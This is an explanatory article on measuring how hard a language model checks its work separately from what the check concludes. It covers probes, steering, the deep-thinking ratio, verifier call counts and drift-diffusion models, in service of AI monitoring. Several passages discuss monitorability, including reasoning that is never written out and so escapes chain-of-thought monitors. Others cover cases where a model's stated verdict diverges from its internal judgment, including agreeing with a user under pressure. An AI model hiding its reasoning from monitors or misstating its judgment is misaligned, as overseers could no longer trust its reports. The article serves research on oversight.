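# Telling apart how hard a language model checks from what its check concludes

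## What a check consists of

Language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to examine something before they act on it. A user's request may be harmful, a factual claim may be false, or the model's own draft answer may contain a mistake. A check is the processing a model uses to examine such things. Someone overseeing the model might want to know how hard it worked at a check and what the check concluded. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, have measured both, but they designed few of their measurements to separate the two.

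In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a simple check. They showed models a question and a candidate answer, followed by the line "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." Two models can give the same answer to this prompt after doing very different amounts of work. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the candidate is 408. One model might output "Yes" straight away, while another first writes a few hundred words in which it multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4, adds the results and tries the multiplication a second way before it outputs "Yes".

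### Effort, judgment, verdict and action

*Checking effort* is how much processing a model spends on a check, whatever the check concludes. The *judgment* is the model's internal assessment of what it checked, in this case that 408 is correct. The *verdict* is the conclusion the model states when asked, and the *action* is what it does afterwards, such as submitting the answer, revising it, refusing or stopping. The terms judgment and verdict come from Jang and colleagues, who distinguish the two because they can differ.

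If both models above go on to submit 408, they differ only in effort. The stated verdict can also change on its own. Suppose the instructions say that "No" means correct and "Yes" means incorrect. A model might apply this reversal on one run and overlook it on the next. Both times it judges 408 to be correct, works equally long and submits 408, but its stated verdict flips. Jang and colleagues found that the judgment can usually still be read from inside the model despite such changes.

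A change in judgment alone is harder to see from outside. Suppose a user presses the model to agree with whatever is on the page, and the model judges 408 correct and 398 incorrect. In both cases it outputs "Yes" after the same amount of text and submits the answer. The action can also vary by itself. A model that judges 398 to be wrong, and says so, may fix it when writing the solution but leave it alone when its job is only to grade.

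*Why Models Know But Don't Say: Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Divergence Between Thinking Tokens and Answers in Open-Weight Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the reasoning that models write with the answers they then give. It found a divergence confined to the reasoning text in 55.4% of cases and one confined to the answer in 0.5%. Reasoning length was about the same whether or not the two diverged. Because the paper compared only text, its results bear on effort and stated conclusions but leave open what the models' underlying judgments were.

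### Why the difference matters

"No problem found" means little if nothing was examined. A model that outputs "Yes" to every candidate answer will never report a problem.

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) built a small verifier that reads a document and a claim, writes a short rationale, and then outputs whether the document supports the claim. They also trained a version on the same data without the rationale. That version still returned a verdict on every claim, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, where guessing scores 50) was 57.5, compared with 78.1 for the version that wrote one. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell which version had produced them.

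The same verifier also shows why a long examination is not itself evidence of a problem. Rao and colleagues sorted its rationales into ten groups by length. With the shortest rationales, the verifier tended to output "YES" when a claim merely reused the document's wording, and with the longest, it tended not to accept claims that the document supported. It performed best with rationales of medium length. Harder claims need more evidence, so they lead to both longer rationales and more mistakes. The pattern therefore does not show that long rationales cause errors, and Rao and colleagues do not conclude that they do.

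*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tested this explanation on models solving mathematics problems. In ordinary samples from one small model, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, a correlation of −0.252. When paired texts followed the same solution plan and differed only in how lengthily they carried it out, the association fell to about zero. The experiment covered solving problems, not checking answers, but the same confound would apply to both. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) reports only a loose correlation between problem difficulty and reasoning length in models trained from scratch on step-by-step search problems, where the researchers could control each problem's complexity. A long check may therefore mean a hard case, a roundabout route through an easy one, or a real fault in what is being checked.

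Extra effort also doesn't guarantee a better conclusion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives one example, picked to illustrate a trend, in which an open model, gpt-oss-20b, tries to recall a date. With more reasoning, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being "fairly sure", though it still lacked the information. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar result for checking itself. Models that reasoned longer before giving a yes-or-no verdict still had trouble detecting the errors of capable answer-writers.

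### Tokens, layers and the chain of thought

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list up through a stack of *layers*. The list as it stands at one layer, for one token, is a *hidden state*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the basic step as

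h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small network) transforms what is already there. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so information can persist from one layer to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and uses those scores to choose one.

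One pass through a model's layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. To take more steps, the model has to write a token and read it back as input, so a text of a thousand tokens allows a thousand successive passes. The text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. It may include *backtracking*, where the model reconsiders an answer it has already proposed, often with a word such as "Wait".

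When He and colleagues erased the chain of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Since accuracy depends on this text, the number of reasoning tokens is a natural first *effort signal*, a measurement intended to track checking effort.

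A chain of thought doesn't show all of a model's processing, because some of it happens inside the layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures that part by how late in the stack of layers the model's prediction for a token settles. The unwritten share is also growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had reached about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes such gains partly to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and partly to changes in architecture. GPT-6 Astra may also run the same layers repeatedly rather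 than once, since *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that it is a looped transformer. A short chain of thought, or none at all, is therefore weak evidence that a model did not check.

### Probes, directions and steering

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers with no labels attached. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from them. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

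score = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researchers collect hidden states from cases where they know the answer and fit w so that positive cases score high and negative cases score low.

One easy way to get w is to average the hidden states of the positive cases and subtract the average of the negative cases. If hidden states had only two numbers, and correct answers averaged (3, 1) and incorrect ones (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1). A new state of (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The correct average would score 5 and the incorrect average 0, so the new state looks more like a correct answer. The difference between the two averages is a *direction*. Moving a hidden state along it makes the state look more like one class and less like the other. Jang and colleagues put the numbers on a common scale,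 then used this method instead of a more finely tuned probe. The tuned probes transferred worse when the question format changed.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Jang and colleagues' readout averaged 0.818 just before the verdict, so given 100 random pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, it would put about 82 in the right order.

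AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold for flagging a case, but a working monitor needs one. The threshold affects the monitor's *false-positive rate*, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 harmless actions and 50 harmful ones. If it catches 40 of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 1,040 alarms, and 1,000 of them are false. A monitor like this needs a low false-positive rate, and at low rates two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a good deal in the share of harmful actions they catch.

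In *steering*, researchers change the hidden state h instead of only reading it. They add a chosen direction v while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observe how the behavior changes. Jang and colleagues did this three quarters of the way through the model's layers. Under the Yes/No format, each unit of strength raised the logit for "correct" relative to the logit for "incorrect" by 2.39, while random directions had almost no effect. However, going from α = −1 to α = 1 raised the rate of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points, so most verdicts did not change.

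### Readable does not mean used

A probe that works shows that the information is in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons: the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the property, later layers may never use the information, and a complicated enough probe can find patterns in noise. Researchers can guard against the last problem by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

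To find out whether the model uses the information, someone has to intervene. One method removes the probe's direction from the hidden state,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

and measures what happens to the output. A change in behavior is evidence of use. No change is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that the features a truth probe reads can differ greatly from those that affect a model's answer. They applied a probe that reads whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, while it was under instructions to answer deceptively. They split the model's hidden state into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The top 100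 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", and they did not make the answers more accurate. The shared features therefore affect the output, but this does not show that they are the model's judgment of truth.

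The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer hidden states between images changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' hidden states, but swapping those states no longer had an effect.

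Steering also has limits, because an added direction can disturb several features at once or affect the output through a path the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of influence, not an explanation of the mechanism.

Being able to read "correct" from a model's hidden state does not prove that the model examined the answer. Jang and colleagues also fitted a readout to the hidden state at the end of the candidate answer, before any question about correctness had appeared, and it already reached 0.741 AUROC. Asking the question raised this to 0.812, but much of what a probe could read was there before anyone had requested a check.

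### Two questions

To show that effort and conclusion can be measured separately, a study would have to vary one while holding the other constant, and measure both. Jang and colleagues examined the judgment and the verdict with some care, but their models gave the verdict in a single token or a short sentence, and the study did not measure effort. Studies of reasoning length count tokens and score answers, but mostly do not examine the judgment.

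The other, practical question is which of the two is the better basis for a monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. An effort signal could add a warning that a model had skipped a check or worked unusually long on one, but it would not reveal what the check concluded. A *verdict signal* is any measurement intended to show what the check concluded, but it can give a confident reading even when the check hardly took place.

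## How checking effort is measured

A model might work out 17 × 24 and then check the answer by multiplying a different way. Most measures of effort count the solving and the checking together, because researchers built them to study how models solve problems. A measure of checking effort has to isolate the processing used for the check, and few of the candidate measures can do that on their own.

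### Counting tokens

The number of tokens in the chain of thought is the simplest measure of effort, and it requires no access to hidden states. But it depends partly on a model's writing style. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that one open reasoning model's shortest chains of thought tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". They then forced two models to begin with "To". Averaged over four benchmarks, this shortened the smaller model's output on the same questions by a factor of 5.4 and the larger one's by 3.3, while the models kept 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy. The short outputs were mostly direct derivations, while the usual ones contained a lot of planning and verification. Some of the missing tokens were therefore probably checks, but the token count doesn't show how many.

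Output length also doesn't reliably increase with difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared output length with people's ratings of how hard mathematics problems were. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.101 for a Llama model and 0.246 for a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Some models write less once problems become very hard, which Lee and colleagues interpret as giving up early. A short output can therefore come from an easy problem or from a hard one on which the model stopped early.

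When a model reaches its output limit, the token count is only a lower bound on what it would have written. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B attempted 497 olympiad problems twice each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt. On 194 of the problems, at least one attempt hit the limit.

### Counting checks

Counting checks measures checking effort more directly than counting tokens. In a chain of thought, one could count words such as "Wait", but the word doesn't guarantee a useful re-examination. When Lin and colleagues appended a single "Wait" to the smaller model's answers to graduate-level science questions, average output rose from 6,189 to 9,376 tokens and accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.9%.

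Calls to an outside checking program are easier to count, because each one leaves a record of when it happened and how it ended. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 500 real software issues to fix, along with a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that code meets a precise written specification. Each call to the verifier ended in acceptance or rejection. In one setting, Ma and colleagues told the model which files and functions needed fixing, and it had to write the specification, an implementation that the verifier accepted, and a matching fix for the real software. They ran this setting with three verifiers on the same issues:

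| Verifier | Calls per issue | Share of calls accepted | Calls per acceptance | Issues passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velvet | 8.92 | 16.6% | 6.0 | 91.8% |
| Nagini | 3.99 | 35.2% | 2.8 | 92.0% |
| Lean | 2.06 | 59.7% | 1.7 | 89.6% |

An issue passed if the verifier accepted the implementation, the fix passed hidden tests, and a panel of language models agreed that the two matched. Claude called Velvet more than four times as often as Lean but got nearly the same results. Ma and colleagues attribute the extra calls to feedback. A failed attempt in Lean returns a list of what remains to be proved, while a failed attempt in Velvet mostly shows that an automatic search didn't finish, so the next try is closer to a guess. Making nine calls on one issue therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad or that the model was especially careful.

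Counting verifier calls separates effort from the final result, since every submission in this setting was eventually accepted, but the count still depends on the results along the way. Multiplying calls per issue by the share accepted gives between 1.2 and 1.5 acceptances per issue for all three verifiers, so nearly all the extra calls were rejections. A model that keeps trying until it succeeds will make more calls whenever it fails more often.

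A minority of much longer attempts also raises the averages. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification and used Nagini, the median was one call per issue, but the mean was 3.5, and one attempt took 88 calls.

Calls to a verifier also vary widely in how long they take. For comparison, Ma and colleagues included a format for structured written requirements, where "verifying" only meant checking that the document was well formed. That check accepted about 99% of calls, each in under a tenth of a second. One attempt to write a specification with Nagini used more than four hours of verifier time. Time is a useful addition to the call count, but it doesn't capture the model's own effort in reading an error message and rewriting a proof, which shows up in its tokens.

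Acceptance means only that the code met the specification, which the model had usually written itself. In a related setting, Ma and colleagues had language models audit 2,000 specifications written by Claude. The auditors rejected 63.6%, mostly for omitting part of the behavior that the issue required. In about three quarters of those attempts, the model had also started editing the software before its first acceptance, so the verifier was often certifying a fix that the model had already chosen. The call log records that a check took place and how it ended, but not whether it covered the right thing.

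### How late a prediction settles

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes the *deep-thinking ratio*, which, unlike either count, reflects what happens within a single pass through the layers. Every token normally passes through the same number of layers, but the model's prediction is close to final after a few layers for some tokens and keeps changing almost to the last layer for others. The paper treats late change as a sign of more effort.

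Take a model with L layers, and let h(t, ℓ) be the hidden state after layer ℓ as the model chooses token t. The method takes the matrix W that normally turns only the last layer's state into next-token scores, and applies it at every layer:

p(t, ℓ) = softmax(W h(t, ℓ)).

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so p(t, ℓ) is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. The next step compares this with the final prediction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

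D(t, ℓ) = H(½p(t, L) + ½p(t, ℓ)) − ½H(p(t, L)) − ½H(p(t, ℓ)).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With entropy in bits, D is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes. At the last layer, D is 0 by definition.

The *settling depth* of a token is the first layer at which D falls to a threshold g or below:

c(t) = the smallest ℓ for which D(t, ℓ) ≤ g.

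The paper defines this through a running minimum over the layers, which picks out the same layer. A token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in the last part of the stack, at layer ⌈ρL⌉ or later, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The main experiments use g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. For a text of T tokens,

deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ ⌈ρL⌉) / T.

Suppose a model with eight layers writes "17 × 24 = 408" as five tokens. Since 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, a token must settle at layer 7 or 8 to count. With invented divergences, the calculation looks like this:

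| Token | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |
| × | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 4 |
| = | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 | 2 |
| 408 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 | 7 |

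Only "408" settles late, so the ratio is 1/5, or 20%. The divergence for "×" rises back above 0.5 at layer 3, but by a quirk of the definition the token still counts as settled, so the later revision does not affect the ratio.

"Settled" is also a loose term at this threshold. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the final layer gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 398 a probability of 0.1. A middle layer that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 still ranks the wrong answer first, but its divergence from the final prediction is about 0.40, low enough to count as settled.

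The paper tested the ratio on eight model settings: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning levels, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses into five groups by their ratio, computed the accuracy of each group, and correlated the two. They did the same for response length. Averaged over the eight model settings, the correlations with accuracy were:

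| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | −0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | −0.55 |
| All four | 0.687 | −0.594 |

The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. But simply preferring shorter responses would have scored 0.594, so the improvement is smaller than the change of sign suggests. On AIME 2024, shortness predicted accuracy better than the ratio did. Each correlation is also calculated from five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual responses. The groups mix responses to different questions, so differences between questions may explain part of the result.

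The choice of distance measure also affects the results. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence changed a correlation from 0.869 to −0.698.

A more basic problem with using these results to support an effort measure is that the paper judges the ratio by how well it picks out right answers. A measure of effort should be high when a model works hard, even if it gets the answer wrong. The better the ratio does on the paper's test, the more it looks like a signal of answer quality.

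The ratio also measures the share of tokens that settle late, not the number of them. In one pair of responses to the same geometry problem, the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. Multiplying length by ratio gives about 3,850 late-settling tokens in the wrong response and about 710 in the right one. The model worked harder on the right answer if effort is measured by the ratio, but more than five times as hard on the wrong one if it is measured by the total. When the researchers raised the reasoning level of gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose and the ratio fell, possibly because the model spread its work over more tokens. The researchers warn that ratios may not be comparable between models, or even between modes of one model.

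### Reading difficulty from hidden states

A *difficulty probe* estimates how hard a question is from the model's hidden states, before the model starts to answer. If models work harder on harder questions, this might serve as an early estimate of effort.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to estimate how hard a problem is. For competition problems graded by how people had performed, the best probe's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the grades. For school-level word problems graded by how language models had performed, the best correlation was only 0.58. The probes may therefore estimate difficulty for people better than difficulty for models, which would make them less useful for measuring a model's effort. But the two sets contained different kinds of problems, so the difference in grading may not explain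 the whole gap.

Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 between their probe and human ratings in three models. In the same models, the correlation between output length and human ratings was at most 0.246. The probe's correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.43 after they controlled for the question's topic and length and the model's uncertainty about its first output token, so these simpler factors explain part of the original correlations.

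Ishraq and colleagues trained probes to predict length directly, using the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B wrote for each of the 497 olympiad problems. Using only the hidden states of the question, probes on four models ranked unseen problems by this length with correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. The probes predict length well, but they don't measure how much a model checks on a particular run. Their output is fixed before the first token of reasoning, so it would be the same whether the model then checked its answer three times or not at all.

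A model could still use the difficulty that the probe reads to decide how long to work. Ishraq and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment on Qwen3.5-4B. They shifted the hidden state of every question token along the probe's direction at layer 15, by two standard deviations toward "harder" or "easier". The model attempted 60 problems twice under each condition.

The push toward "harder" raised the probe's reading in later layers by 0.187 on the logarithmic scale, and the push toward "easier" lowered it by 0.186. If reasoning length had followed the reading, responses in the "harder" condition would have been about 30 to 45% longer than in the "easier" one. The observed difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 9% shorter to 12% longer. Accuracy didn't change either, so the push had not simply damaged the model.

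This is good evidence that the direction didn't control length at that layer and strength. Difficulty could still matter in some other way, because the probe's information is spread over 20 to 50 directions and the experiment pushed along only one of them, in one model.

Other interventions on difficulty did change response length, but not consistently. Lee and colleagues identified attention heads, small units within a layer's attention mechanism, that responded more to hard or to easy problems, and scaled their outputs up or down. Making problems look harder to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shortened its responses to the easiest group from 809 to 692 tokens on average. A similar intervention lengthened the Llama model's responses by 267 tokens. The control results were also mixed. When Lee and colleagues tried to make problems look easier to Qwen, scaling randomly chosen heads moved an independent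 probe's reading further than scaling the selected heads did.

Lugoloobi and Russell steered a small mathematics model toward "easy", which shortened its output and raised its accuracy. In their main example, the unsteered model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the output limit, while the steered model wrote a normal solution. Removing such repetition shortens a response, but it doesn't show that the model treated the problem as easier and did less work as a result.

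### Directions that change thinking speed

Lin and colleagues had more success by starting from how models write rather than how hard the question is. They collected a fast and a slow response to each of many mathematics problems and kept only the pairs in which both were correct. They cut each pair to its opening steps, at similar lengths, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then extracted one main direction per layer from the differences between the fast and slow states. Because both responses in every pair were correct, the direction was unlikely to reflect whether an answer was right.

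They then added this direction to the hidden states in a range of layers, at every token the model generated. A positive strength should make the model faster and a negative one slower. On the 2024 AIME problems, average length and accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Faster (+4) | Unsteered | Slower (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,943 tokens, 50.4% | 12,451 tokens, 52.5% | 15,145 tokens, 55.4% |
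| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8,000 tokens, 60.8% | 10,680 tokens, 69.2% | 14,255 tokens, 73.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 12,192 tokens, 76.2% | 13,627 tokens, 76.7% | 15,192 tokens, 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14,131 tokens, 73.8% | 14,754 tokens, 75.0% | 15,910 tokens, 75.4% |

Response length changed as expected in all four models, though by very different amounts, so something in the hidden states influences how much these models write. Ishraq and colleagues' result may differ because of the direction steered, since a representation of how hard a question is need not determine how long the answer is. It may also differ because of the size of the intervention. Lin and colleagues steered many layers throughout the response, while Ishraq and colleagues steered one layer and only while the model read the question.

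Steering along this direction changed accuracy as well as length, so it doesn't isolate effort. It also affected more than checking. Lin and colleagues observed that steering toward slower reasoning produced more validation and backtracking, but also more deliberate reasoning at each step. They didn't count how many of the extra tokens belonged to checks.

In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) derived a similar direction by contrasting prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking with prompts that asked for a direct answer. A small added network reads the model's hidden state and either adds the direction once more or lets the model continue to its output. They report 30 to 50% fewer tokens at equal or better accuracy. The number of additions is a measure of effort that never appears in the text, but each one only adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, so it isn't equivalent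 to a written token or a pass through the layers.

### Picking out the check

Of these measures, only verifier calls isolate checking by themselves, and they capture only the checking that the model hands to an outside program. The others need a way to identify which part of the model's processing belongs to the check.

The cleanest way to measure checking effort is to choose a task that consists entirely of checking. If the model has to judge a finished answer, as in the fact verifier that Rao and colleagues built, every token it writes before the verdict is part of the check, even if it solves the problem again. A researcher could then use the token count or the deep-thinking ratio without including the work of producing the original answer.

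Checking is harder to separate from solving when a model does both in one chain of thought. A researcher could count the tokens after the first proposed answer, but this would leave out checks of earlier steps and include later reasoning that isn't checking. Cutting the chain of thought short at different points can show how much of it the answer depends on, but a check that confirms a correct answer would look like wasted text because it doesn't change the answer.

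Late settling doesn't distinguish checking from ordinary calculation. Lin and colleagues computed a measure similar to the deep-thinking ratio, the average divergence between a set of early layers and the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens included backtracking words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", but also "multiply" and "equals", which are part of ordinary calculation.

The deep-thinking ratio may be most useful when measured early in a response, before the model checks its answer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* also used the ratio to choose among 48 responses to each problem, taking a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.0% with the ratio computed over whole responses and 94.7% with only the first 50 tokens. After 50 tokens, a model has barely begun a competition problem and is unlikely to have an answer to check.

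A model can also generate a lot of text and still check poorly. Ishraq and colleagues inserted contradictions into olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B could normally solve, so the right response was to say that no solution existed. On the 20% of problems whose wording the model found most predictable, it caught the contradiction in 23% of attempts and reached its 32,000-token limit in 40%. On the least predictable 20%, it caught the contradiction in 39% of attempts and reached the limit in 24%. Problem length explains part of this pattern, and the study covered only one model. But if thoroughness were measured by token count, many of the attempts that missed the contradiction would rank among the most thorough.

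## How to test whether effort and conclusion are separate

Suppose a model has checked 1,000 requests, and researchers want to train a probe that reads whether each check ended in rejection. Half of the checks were long and half were short. The model rejected 90% of the requests it checked at length and accepted 90% of those it checked briefly:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Long check | 450 | 50 |
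| Short check | 50 | 450 |

A probe that uses only length, and outputs "rejected" after every long check, is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases. Testing it on new checks from the same source would not reveal the problem, because long checks mostly end in rejection there too. If the researchers instead collect 250 checks of each of the four kinds, the same probe is right in only 500 cases, no better than guessing. So 90% accuracy on the original data doesn't show that the hidden states contain the model's conclusion. Probes can also pick up things other than length by accident. Deception probes, for example, can pick up surface cues in the prompt.

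Reasoning models produce data with imbalances like this. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to a set of visual puzzles. In the four models with the most data, the chains of thought behind wrong answers were between 1.47 and 3.13 standard deviations longer on a logarithmic scale. The models were solving puzzles rather than checking answers, so this doesn't show what long checks tend to conclude. But a correctness probe trained on these attempts could score well by detecting only length.

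Such a probe might then fail on another model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the middle groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group was 84.4%, only a few points below its peak.

Length can also distort what researchers measure inside a model. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, followed the hidden state from token to token while models solved programming, mathematics and logic problems. They measured how direct its path was:

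directness = distance from start to end / total distance traveled.

A path that wanders at random for N steps ends up roughly √N steps from where it began, so its directness is about 1/√N. Directness therefore falls from 0.10 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400, even though the path is still wandering at random. Harder problems led to longer responses, so their paths looked less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that length predicted. Among the reasoning models, the median correlation between difficulty and directness then became positive for all three kinds of problem, ranging from 0.05 in mathematics to 0.41 in programming.

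### When time reveals the conclusion

Long checks need not lean toward rejection. The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions between two options, shows when the time a decision takes gives away its result. In this model, noisy evidence X builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, at 0 and a. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, write the process as

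dX = v dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise and σ is its size, here 1. Let the upper boundary mean "accept" and the lower one "reject". The sign of the drift v then shows which conclusion the evidence favors, and its size shows how strongly. The boundary separation a is a measure of caution, because a wider gap requires more evidence before the process stops.

If the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries,

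chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−va)),

mean time = (a / 2v) tanh(va / 2).

Reversing the sign of v turns an 88% chance of accepting into a 12% chance, but the mean time stays the same, because the minus signs in the time formula cancel. If the evidence starts at some other point x, the formulas become

chance of accepting = (1 − exp(−2vx)) / (1 − exp(−2va)),

mean time = (a × chance of accepting − x) / v.

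| Drift v | Separation a | Start x | Chance of accepting | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

When a drift-diffusion model starts halfway between its two decision boundaries, a longer decision time can mean weaker evidence (a drift rate of v = 0.5) or more caution (a boundary separation of a = 4), but it doesn't show which way the decision went.

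A biased start changes this. In the last two rows, the process begins three quarters of the way toward "accept". Acceptances now take 0.42 on average and rejections 0.99, whichever way the evidence points. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models in road traffic, explains that the process generally needs less evidence to reach the nearer boundary, so that response is both faster and more likely. A model that leaned toward accepting requests would therefore take longer to reject them, and rejections would be concentrated among its long checks, as in the first table.

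Decision time can also indicate whether a conclusion is right without indicating what it is. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) derives decision times separately for correct and wrong responses. When the process starts halfway between the thresholds and the strength of evidence is fixed, the two are equal on average. But if half the cases are easy (a drift of 2 in either direction) and half are hard (0.5), all with a = 2, wrong conclusions take 0.90 on average and right ones 0.67, because most errors come from the hard cases. Decision time still doesn't distinguish acceptances from rejections if the two are equally common at each level of difficulty.

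Applying the drift-diffusion model here is an analogy, since a language model may not gather evidence at a steady rate or stop at a fixed boundary. No published work appears to fit the model to how long language models reason. A simple version would not need much data. The "EZ" method estimates drift and boundary separation from accuracy and the mean and variance of response times. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that this method assumes evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and drift does not vary between trials. An extension described in *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* also uses the mean time of incorrect responses, which lets it estimate a biased start.

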